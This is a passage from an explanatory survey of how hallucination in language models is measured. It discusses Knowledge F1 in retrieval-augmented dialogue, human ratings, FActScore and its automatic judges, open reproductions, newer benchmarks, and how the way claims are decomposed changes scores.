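Retrieval raises ordinary F1 by 1.5 points and Knowledge F1 by 8.3. Shuster and colleagues concluded that the models were using the knowledge appropriately, but the other scores in the Knowledge F1 column make that harder to accept on this metric alone. BART with the wizard's passage scores 61.2, while the person who chose that passage scores 35.9. This gap doesn't show that the model is more truthful, because people rephrase what they read and add remarks of their own. A system can always raise its score by copying more, so a higher score is not always better.

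A low score is ambiguous too. The retriever's five passages included the wizard's sentence only 36.8% of the time. When they didn't, BART could have drawn accurately on another passage and still shared few words with the wizard's sentence. Knowledge F1 therefore partly measures whether the system talked about the same thing as the wizard.

The same caution applies to the paper's claim that retrieval helps more on unfamiliar topics. On test topics that occur in the training data, FiD-RAG scored 70% higher than BART (29.6 against 17.4). On new topics, it scored 85% higher (27.8 against 15.0). These scores measure word overlap, so they don't show how many false statements either system made.

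### What the human raters found

Raters from the researchers' own laboratory judged 100 replies from each system to conversations on new topics. They saw the conversation, the wizard's reply and passage, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. One question was "Does the response contain some knowledgeable, correct information?" Another was "Is some of the model output factually incorrect? An admixture of ideas?" Raters could also answer that a case was unclear.

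The margins below are rough 95% sampling errors for 100 replies. The Knowledge F1 scores are for the retrieval systems on new topics in the validation set.

| System | Passages | Some correct information | Some false information | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 34.1% | 68.2% ± 9 | |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% ± 6 | 24.6 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% ± 7 | 22.7 |
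| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% ± 8 | 21.1 |
| RAG-Token DPR-Poly | 5 | 97.7% | 20.9% ± 8 | 24.4 |
| RAG-Turn Doc-Then-Turn | 5 | 94.3% | 15.6% ± 7 | 24.3 |
| RAG-Turn Doc-Only | 5 | 94.0% | 21.0% ± 8 | 23.3 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% ± 5 | 25.5 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% ± 8 | 22.3 |

(DPR-Poly adds a network that re-ranks the search results, and the RAG-Turn systems search separately for different turns of the conversation.)

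The effect of retrieval is far too large to be chance. The share of replies with a false statement was 60 percentage points lower for FiD-RAG with five passages than for BART, a relative drop of 88%. The raters were not independent, and they could probably tell from the presence of a retrieved passage which kind of system they were judging, but this is unlikely to account for a 60-point difference.

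Smaller differences are less certain. Shuster and colleagues argued that giving a model more passages can increase hallucination. FiD-RAG's rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, slightly more than sampling error would explain, but RAG-Token's rise from 17.0% to 21.5% is well within sampling error. They also claimed that RAG-Token hallucinates more than RAG-Sequence, but with rates of 17.0% and 9.6%, 100 replies per system are too few to establish a difference.

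A reply can count as both knowledgeable and hallucinated, because each question asks about only "some" of the reply. "Moreau was born in Lyon in 1964" gets a yes to both if the city is right and the year is wrong. For RAG-Token DPR-Poly, 97.7% of replies were knowledgeable and 20.9% were hallucinated. If both percentages describe the same replies, at least 18.6% of the replies contained both correct and false information, which is nearly all of the hallucinated ones. The hallucination rate also counts a reply with one wrong date the same as a reply that is invented throughout.

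Raters rated BART alone as the most engaging system, at 85.5%, compared with 78.0% for FiD-RAG with five passages and 71.2% for RAG-Sequence. The paper concluded that greater factuality does not seem to reduce conversational ability. This conclusion is fair for FiD-RAG, whose gap from BART is within sampling error, but not for RAG-Sequence.

One exchange in the paper shows why the date of the reference matters. A user calls the footballer Thierry Henry one of his favourite players. BART alone replied, falsely, that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG gave the correct year, 1977, but added that Henry was the current manager of Monaco. He held that job when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made, but had since left. A rater who relies on the retrieved passage would accept this outdated reply, while one who checks the news would not. Knowledge F1 can't distinguish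 support from current accuracy, because it depends only on word overlap with the wizard's passage.

### Does Knowledge F1 follow the ratings?

Shuster and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.95 between Knowledge F1 and the hallucination rate across the nine systems, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. They recommended Knowledge F1 for future evaluations.

Much of the −0.95 correlation comes from BART, which is far from the other systems on both measures. Without BART, the correlation across the eight retrieval systems in the table is about −0.72, and with only eight points the true value could be anything from almost zero to about −0.94. So there is good evidence that Knowledge F1 can distinguish a system with retrieval from one without, but only weak evidence that it can rank retrieval systems.

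The size of a gain in Knowledge F1 also doesn't show how much hallucination fell. On the new test topics, the score rose by 5.8 points from BART to RAG-Token, and the hallucination rate fell by 51 points. From RAG-Token to FiD-RAG, the score rose by 7.0 points, but the rate fell by only 9. This matters because the paper treats falls in Knowledge F1 as signs of hallucination in experiments without human ratings. With 100 passages, for example, FiD-RAG scored 16.6 on new validation topics, not far above BART without retrieval on the test topics. The model may have hallucinated heavily or discussed other passages. The ratings at 25 passages support the first explanation but don't confirm it.

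Honovich and colleagues tested word overlap on individual replies. They labelled 1,088 replies by two Wizard of Wikipedia chatbots as consistent or inconsistent with the passage, so this is a test of faithfulness. They deliberately chose inconsistent replies that were clear and coherent.

| Chatbot | Mean F1, consistent replies | Mean F1, inconsistent replies | Mean F1, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
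| dodecaDialogue | 0.426 | 0.299 | 0.325 |
| MemNet | 0.526 | 0.270 | 0.337 |

Inconsistent replies share fewer words with the passage on average, but replies drawn at random score nearly as low, presumably because many are small talk. A threshold that flags the inconsistent replies would also flag many that make no factual claim.

The researchers then simulated systems by mixing the labelled replies so that between 5% and 25% were inconsistent. Word overlap ranked these systems fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.878 with the human labels. An entailment model reached 0.922, and the paper's own metric, which checks answers to generated questions, reached 0.980. This test was easy for word overlap because the simulated systems drew on the same pool of replies, so they differed in how often they were inconsistent but hardly in style. Real systems also differ in how much they copy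 from the reference knowledge and how much they chat, and both affect the overlap score.

### Unsupported statements by people

In the same dataset, a user asks which Elvis Presley song the wizard likes best. The wizard names "Hound Dog" and adds that his grandfather heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis. This is a good reply, but no Wikipedia passage is likely to support it.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 human replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia training data against their reference passages. The linguists found that 19.7% were wholly hallucinated and 42.3% partly, a total of 62%. Crowdworkers who checked 4,000 replies put the total at 74.4%.

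As in the study of BBC summaries, unsupported statements counted as hallucinations even if they were true. Opinions and personal experiences also counted, and 50.9% of the hallucinated replies consisted mainly of them. The 62% for people therefore isn't comparable with the 68.2% that Shuster and colleagues found for BART, which concerned factual errors.

The result still matters because a model trained on these replies learns to go beyond its passage, and ordinary F1 scores it higher for doing so, as with XSum and ROUGE. Dziri and colleagues trained three models on Wizard of Wikipedia and gave them the passage. GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies and a BART-based model called DoHA in 68.5%. CTRL, whose designers had added controls to keep it close to the passage, hallucinated in 36.0%.

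CTRL achieved this largely by copying. In 42.0% of its replies, everything came from the passage but the reply did not fit the conversation, compared with 8.5% of people's replies. Most of these replies repeated much or all of the passage. They would get high Knowledge F1 scores, so Knowledge F1, like entailment, would make a poor training target.

The score is even less informative for CMU_DoG, a set of conversations about films that Shuster and colleagues also used. The human replies had a Knowledge F1 of 5.2, while BART scored 6.6 without seeing any passage. Two findings from Dziri and colleagues help explain this. The passages average 215 words, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia, so a short reply can cover only a small part of one. Also, 61.4% of the human replies they sampled had no support in the passage.

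### Retrieval in newer systems

Unsupported claims remain common on difficult material, even though retrieval is now standard in commercial chatbots and the models behind it are far stronger than BART. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) paired four language models, including GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with two retrievers. They tested the resulting eight systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil law. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

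Neural retrievers did not always do better than word matching. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 gave a hallucinated answer 20.1% of the time with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 36.2% of the time with the neural retriever E5. In 2021, by contrast, Shuster and colleagues found that a neural retriever gave a higher Knowledge F1 than word matching.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the main rate, which also counts unsupported claims, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on civil law the strict rate is 16.6% and the main rate is 8.3%. The two rates were presumably not computed from the same comparisons, so it is best not to rely on the strict figures. The study also had no condition without retrieval, so it shows how often these systems still fail with retrieval but not how much retrieval helped.

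*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without web search. Its benchmark contains 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding. A second model generates two follow-up questions as the user. Outside coding, the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then looks up the source, and the claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, has the wrong details or doesn't support the claim. For coding, the judge checks for invented packages and functions and labels the response as a whole.

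| Model and domain | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, average | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, average | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% |

Search halved the average rate for one model, cut it by less than a third for the other, and did not change GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases. Newer models have since replaced both. The rates without search also overstate factual errors, because a model citing from memory can state a true fact and still fail on the citation. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations rather than more accurate claims.

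The breakdown for research questions supports this. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think the models differ because they cite different kinds of sources. GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. If they are right, a model can lower its hallucination rate by choosing sources that are easier to read, even where a specialist would have wanted the paper.

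## Counting supported facts in biographies

A wrong year can lower a word-overlap score no more than a harmless rewording does. Min and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each statement separately. Their metric, FActScore, is the percentage of atomic facts in a text that a knowledge source supports. They tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Researchers still use the metric, or at least its list of people, on models from 2025 and 2026.

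### The formula and its assumptions

For a model *M*, a knowledge source *C* and a biography *y*:

f(*y*) = atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports / all atomic facts in *y*

FActScore(*M*) = average of f(*y*) over the prompts that *M* answers

Suppose a model writes the four-claim text about Ada Moreau, and her Wikipedia article gives the correct prize date and omits her post in Oslo. Wikipedia then supports only her birthplace, so f(*y*) is 25%. Suppose the model also writes a biography of someone else, in which 30 of the 40 facts are supported, and declines to write a third. Its FActScore is the mean of 25% and 75%, or 50%, because the declined biography is excluded and the other two have equal weight, whatever their length.

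Counting supported facts distinguishes between texts with different proportions of unsupported statements. In an illustration by Min and colleagues, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10.0%, but both would score zero under a rule that fails any text with an unsupported statement.

The formula rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, every fact matters equally, and statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. Under the second assumption, a person's nationality has the same weight as a minor television role. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because both meet these conditions reasonably well. They advise against using the metric on debatable subjects or with sources that often disagree.

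The restriction to answered prompts also matters, because a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) presents a method that combines several responses into one and sometimes abstains. The original responses about the subjects it leaves out had low scores on average, so dropping them would raise the FActScore even if every other response stayed the same. The paper therefore reports the response rate and the numbers of supported and unsupported facts beside the score, much as Min and colleagues recommend.

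### From 183 names to labelled facts

Min and colleagues first computed the score by hand, for three systems: InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT; ChatGPT itself; and the search-based PerplexityAI. The procedure had four steps:

1. They drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a database of structured facts. The draw gave equal weight to 20 categories, which combined five levels of fame with four regions of the world.
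2. They sent each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name, and used rules to filter out responses that declined.
3. InstructGPT split each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the result. They split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
4. Freelance fact-checkers marked facts that had nothing to do with the prompt as Irrelevant. They checked the rest against the English Wikipedia and marked them as Supported or Not-supported.

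The labelling cost about $4 per biography. The sample gives obscure people as much weight as famous ones, so the average score is probably lower than a typical user's experience would suggest.

| System | Facts per biography | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 96% |
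| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 90% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 88% |

Two fact-checkers labelled the same biographies for 10% of the data. The last column shows how often they agreed, which was lowest for PerplexityAI. If those figures cover all three labels, the label frequencies in the table imply kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

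Most disagreements were matters of judgement, and only 21% were plain mistakes. One biography called Gerhard Fischer an inventor. His Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title and credits him with the first patent for a metal detector, but also reports that Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier. The first assumption requires support for a fact to be beyond debate, which is hard to claim here.

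### Rare people and later sentences

All three systems did worse on less famous people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the least known. PerplexityAI's score also fell, by half, even though it uses search. Min and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of short questions, in which systems with retrieval still did well on rare subjects.

Scores also fell towards the end of a biography. The authors suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with facts that are common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones. A test that asks only for a birthplace would miss both effects.

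### Irrelevant facts count as failures

The FActScore column is the percentage of supported facts divided by the percentage of prompts answered. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% divided by 90.7% gives 71.5%, up to rounding. Irrelevant facts count in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. If irrelevant facts were excluded, PerplexityAI would score about 85% (64.9 / 76.0), ChatGPT about 65% and InstructGPT about 49%. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are averages over biographies of different lengths.

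Some of these facts depend on an earlier error. A biography of the singer Ylona Garcia listed *Maalaala Mo Kaya* among her television appearances, a claim Wikipedia did not support. The splitting step also produced the fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show. This is true, but the annotators marked it as irrelevant because it only expanded on the unsupported claim.

Other irrelevant facts are about the wrong subject. In response to a prompt about John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. PerplexityAI made this error in 24.7% of its biographies, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT and 1.3% for ChatGPT, because it copied search results that had little to do with the prompt.

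Counting such sentences as failures is defensible, since a reader who asked about John Estes has no use for facts about William, but it means the score measures relevance as well as support. Of the facts in PerplexityAI's biographies, about 12% failed the check against Wikipedia and 16% were irrelevant. Even the facts that failed the check were not all false, so PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% does not mean that 28.5% of its statements were false.

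### Why "not supported" is not "false"

To find out what the Not-supported label covered, Min and colleagues examined 30 such facts from PerplexityAI's biographies.

| Reason for the label | Facts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A single Wikipedia sentence contradicts the fact | 13 | 43.3% |
| The fact is missing from pages that ought to mention it | 7 | 23.3% |
| The statement is subjective | 5 | 16.7% |
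| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | 10.0% |
| The fact is irrelevant | 1 | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% |

The contradictions are clear errors. One biography dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023, when Wikipedia gives November 2020.

Claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention are harder to judge. PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. Wikipedia's lists of film credits are fairly complete, so the omission is good evidence that the claim is false. Another biography stated that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, which his page doesn't mention either. People often give to charity without Wikipedia recording it, so that omission is much weaker evidence.

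The subjective statements included a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Wikipedia quotes but PerplexityAI had copied as if it were fact. The annotation errors mostly concerned facts that appeared outside the person's own page. For example, Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a member of its staff, but his own article doesn't mention that he worked there.

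With only 30 facts, the share of direct contradictions could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths. It may also differ for systems without search.

A second check used 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had stated about rare or very rare people. Min and colleagues searched the whole web and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. If a tenth of all ChatGPT's unsupported facts were true, its score would rise by about three points. Wikipedia's gaps therefore don't explain most of the low scores, at least if the web search was thorough. (The other 27 facts were not necessarily false, of course. Some true things about obscure people are not on the web.)

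PerplexityAI also attached citations to some sentences, but these did not help readers identify the supported ones, since 36.0% of supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of unsupported ones. These figures don't show whether the cited pages backed the sentences, so they don't measure citation precision or recall.

### Letting a model do the checking

At $4 per biography, few developers would pay to test every new model by hand. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic estimator:

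1. InstructGPT splits the biography into atomic facts.
2. A retriever finds the five passages on the person's Wikipedia page that are most relevant to each fact.
3. A judge model receives the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. In some versions, a second model hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates its probability from Wikipedia text. The fact passes this test if the average probability is above a threshold, and it counts as supported only if the judge passes it as well.

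The last step, the probability test, is included because judges sometimes rely on their own assumptions. The LLaMA judge labelled the false statement "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" as "True", with or without passages from Wikipedia, apparently because of the name. The probability test rejected the statement based on a passage that describes Oboh as a Canadian architect.

Min and colleagues compared ChatGPT and a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model LLaMA as judges. The table shows how close the resulting scores were to the human ones.

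| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Random labels | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA judge | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA judge and probability test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT judge | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

The paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2% for the estimator. This is the gap in percentage points between the estimated and human scores, and it applies only if one chooses the best version of the estimator for each system. The version that used LLaMA with the probability test came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. The version that used ChatGPT as the judge was within a point for PerplexityAI but about five and seven points too high for the other two. Someone with a new model and no human labels can't tell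 which version to trust. Min and colleagues recommend running both and reporting how well they correlate, though a high correlation doesn't show which of two different scores is right.

### Errors that cancel

The gap between averages can be small even when many labels are wrong. Suppose a judge checks 100 facts, of which 60 are supported. If it wrongly passes 15 unsupported facts and wrongly fails 15 supported ones, it still marks 60 facts as supported, although 30 of its labels are wrong.

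| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Not supported | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge passes 60 of the 100 facts, so its estimated score of 60% is exactly right, even though 30 of its labels are wrong. A second judge whose only mistakes were passing ten unsupported facts would have fewer wrong labels, but its estimated score would be 70%, ten points too high.

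The paper's appendix shows that this happened with the real judges. There, accuracy on single facts means each method's F1 score for finding unsupported facts.

| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA judge | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA judge and probability test | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT judge | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

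The ChatGPT judge was the most accurate on individual facts for all three systems. Yet for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, its average was further from the human score than the average from LLaMA with the probability test, because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, counting unsupported facts as supported. Random labels put InstructGPT's score 7.5 points too high, while the plain LLaMA judge put it 14.1 points too high, even though the judge was far better at recognising unsupported facts.

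Labeling errors that balance out do little harm when a developer wants a rough idea of a model's average performance, but every wrong label matters to an editor who wants to delete the unsupported sentences from a biography. Even the best F1 for PerplexityAI, 65.8, would leave the editor with many missed errors or false alarms.

Errors that cancel for one model also need not cancel for another. Let *p* be the true share of supported facts, *a* the share of unsupported facts that the judge passes, and *b* the share of supported facts that it fails. Then:

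estimated score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

In the example, *a* is 15/40, or 37.5%, and *b* is 15/60, or 25%. The estimate is correct when *p* is 60%. If the judge kept these error rates, a model whose true score was 20% would get 45%, and one whose true score was 90% would get 71%. The models would stay in the right order, but a true gap of 70 points would shrink to 26.

Real error rates vary between texts, so the formula doesn't predict exact scores. But it helps explain why LLaMA with the probability test did well on two systems and underrated PerplexityAI, whose biographies had the largest share of supported facts. It is also a reason for caution with newer models, because Min and colleagues validated their biography estimator on scores between 42% and 72%. A judge whose errors roughly cancel out in that range could seriously underrate a model that is right 95% of the time.

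Better retrieval might remove some of the errors. In 21 of 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT judge, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. Deciding that an actor did not appear in a film often requires reading the whole page, so five passages may not be enough.

There is little evidence for subjects other than biography. Min and colleagues tried ten prompts about research papers on natural language processing, using a collection of such papers as the source. ChatGPT scored 73.6% by the estimator and 66.2% by their own labels.

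### Twelve models and a human baseline

Min and colleagues used the estimator to rate 6,500 biographies of 500 other people, some written by humans and the rest by twelve models. Checking them all by hand would have cost about $26,000. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored much higher than the open models of early 2023, and larger versions of the same model scored higher than smaller ones.

All the models scored well below the human-written biographies. But the comparison favours the humans, because their texts came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the estimator checked them against Wikipedia.

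Biographies with equal scores could also contain very different numbers of facts. The 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts and Vicuna's 46. On average, roughly seven facts were supported and ten unsupported in an Alpaca biography, compared with 18 and 27 in a Vicuna biography. A reader would learn more from Vicuna but also pick up more errors. FActScore measures only factual precision, so it does not reflect either difference.

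### Reproducing the score with open models

The original estimator depends on commercial models, and the first LLaMA weights are no longer easy to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, replaced both with models that anyone can download. They gave four candidate judges the human-corrected facts from the original study:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
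| Human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

As a judge, Qwen was only 0.3 points off for InstructGPT but 18.9 points too low for PerplexityAI, so a close match on one model can be misleading. Gemma had the smallest total error, so Lage and Ostermann chose it as the judge. They chose Olmo to split the text; its training data are public, and its atomic facts resembled the human ones almost as closely as Gemma's did. They evaluated judges only by the gap between average scores, so their results don't show how often Gemma labels individual facts correctly.

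They then ran the full system on biographies generated by ten models in the original study. The table compares its scores with those of the two original estimators for five of the models.

| Model | ChatGPT judge | LLaMA judge and probability test | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 36.9% | 29.1% |
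| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

Across the ten models, OpenFActScore's correlation with each original estimator was over 0.99. The ranking was almost the same, except that ChatGPT scored half a point higher than GPT-4 with the LLaMA judge. But GPT-4's score was 23 points lower in the last column than in the first, even though the biographies and the reference were the same.

Both results can be true under the formula for judge errors. If *a* and *b* are constant, the estimated score is a linear function of the true score, so two judges can correlate perfectly and still differ on every model's score. The reproduction is therefore good evidence that open models can rank other models by FActScore, but it does not establish GPT-4's factual precision.

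The lower scores may come from the splitting step. When given human-corrected facts, Gemma rated InstructGPT slightly too high, and the original judges gave InstructGPT fairly similar scores on both sets of people. Olmo's atomic facts are therefore the most obvious remaining difference, although Lage and Ostermann did not test this explanation.

### Newer models, and three different scores

Results for recent models vary too much for differences between the models to be the only cause. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) used the original 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source and a language model as the judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a factual precision of 13.3%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 14.1%, and Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the four open models tested, had 14.0%. ChatGPT had scored 58.3% on the same people in 2023.

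These models' low scores are more likely to reflect a lack of evidence for the judge than such a large drop in accuracy from ChatGPT. The passages that Jafari and colleagues retrieved yielded an average of only 11.4 distinct facts per person, while GPT-4o-mini made about 28 claims, so many true claims may have had nothing to support them. The judge also marked far more claims as "not supported" than as "contradicted", which fits this explanation.

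OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results at the other extreme. OpenAI used the FActScore prompts but changed most of the procedure. Its o3 model listed the factual claims in each response, leaving out any irrelevant to the prompt. It then ran up to three web searches for evidence on each claim and marked the claim true, false or unsure. The results are error rates per claim, so lower is better.

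| Model | Without web access | With web access |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not reported |

The large gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3, both of which OpenAI has since replaced, is probably real because the same judge checked both in the same way. But an error rate of 3.7% in OpenAI's test does not correspond to a FActScore of 96.3%. Irrelevant claims are not in the denominator, and a true claim that Wikipedia omits can pass if the judge finds it elsewhere. Claims marked "unsure" presumably don't count as errors either, whereas the original annotators would have had to label them Supported or Not-supported.

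The grader's accuracy is uncertain too. On a separate set of real ChatGPT conversations, human checkers agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but grading errors on even a few percent of claims would matter when the rates being compared are 1.0% and 3.7%.

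Some papers keep the original procedure and change only the labels. *IUQ* (2026), a study of how to estimate a model's uncertainty about its own claims, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks GPT-4o to judge it "correct" or "incorrect". Because Wikipedia is the only source, a true claim that it omits could well be labeled "incorrect", and a reader who sees only the final numbers could not tell that this had happened.

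The number of claims matters even when the procedure stays the same. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports factual precision for biographies written by Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, before and after extra training on true and false statements in Hindi. Unlike FActScore, this precision score pools the claims from all the biographies.

| Training | Language of biographies | Claims per person | Correct claims per person | Factual precision |
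|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 12.74 | 5.26 | 41.3% |
| Chemical elements, paper's method | English | 11.56 | 5.20 | 45.0% |
| None | Hindi | 11.72 | 3.22 | 27.5% |
| Cities, standard method | Hindi | 3.38 | 1.14 | 33.7% |
| Animals, paper's method | Hindi | 13.12 | 4.86 | 37.0% |

In English, training on chemical elements raised precision by almost four points without adding any correct claims. The model made fewer incorrect ones, which is still an improvement. In Hindi, standard training on statements about cities raised precision by six points, but the biographies lost almost two thirds of their correct claims. Training on statements about animals with the paper's own method raised both precision and the number of correct claims. A table that reported only precision would show all three results as gains.

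## How the unit of scoring changes the result

A text's factuality score can change a lot with the unit of scoring, even when its errors stay the same. The table shows this for the text about Ada Moreau ("Moreau was born in Lyon and won the Keller Prize in 1989. She taught in Oslo and studied in Vienna."), in which the prize date and the claim about Vienna are false.

| Unit of scoring | True units | Factuality |
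|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Sentence | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Claim | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Claim, with the prize and its year separated | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Claim, after the model adds three trivial truths | 5 of 7 | 71% |

Each sentence contains a false claim, so both fail if a sentence must be entirely true to pass. Scoring the prize and its year as separate claims raises the score because part of the original claim was true. Adding trivial claims such as "Moreau was a person" raises it further, even though both errors remain.

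### Seven ways to split the same biographies

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the splitting step matters. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of the twelve models that Min and colleagues had rated, and split them into claims in seven ways. Six of the methods prompted an OpenAI model. The seventh used a grammatical parser to extract each verb with its subject and objects, then a language model to turn the fragments into sentences. The same LLaMA-based estimator checked all the claims.

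| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the original sentence | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| FActScore examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Coarse prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
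| Fine prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The researchers wrote the fine prompt themselves. Its examples follow Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so each claim gives one property of one thing or one relation between two. It produced more than twice as many claims as the coarse prompt, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%. The number of claims therefore matters less than one might expect from the Moreau example, at least for averages over many biographies. Scores for individual models varied more, with GPT-4's ranging from 51.1% to 56.1% across the six prompts.

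Badly split claims distorted the scores more. From a mention of civil rights, the parser produced the claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state. FActScore counts such claims as errors by the model that wrote the biography. GPT-4 scored highest with each of the six prompts but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca 65B. The three models' parser scores were within 1.2 points of each other.

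Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that does not follow from the sentence it came from. With the original FActScore prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%, and ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%. ChatGPT may have gained so much because the data still contained refusals, which the splitters also processed.

They also propose ranking splitters by the number of claims per biography that follow from the text, and the fine prompt scores highest. This measure is a good test for invented claims but a weaker one for repetition, because a splitter that lists "Nash earned a degree" and then "Nash earned a degree in mathematics" gets credit for both.

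Some measurement error remains even when a text should contain no factual errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes biographies rebuilt by merging claims that should all have been true. These biographies scored 94.4% and 92.7%, depending on which model had supplied the claims. In a sample of 20 texts with errors, the merging step had introduced the error in five.

### Obvious and repeated claims

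A splitter can turn one fact into several overlapping claims, even when the model states it only once. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples from SAFE, an automatic fact-checker that Wei and colleagues released in 2024. From one description of Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house is a museum, the model gets credit for that fact several times.

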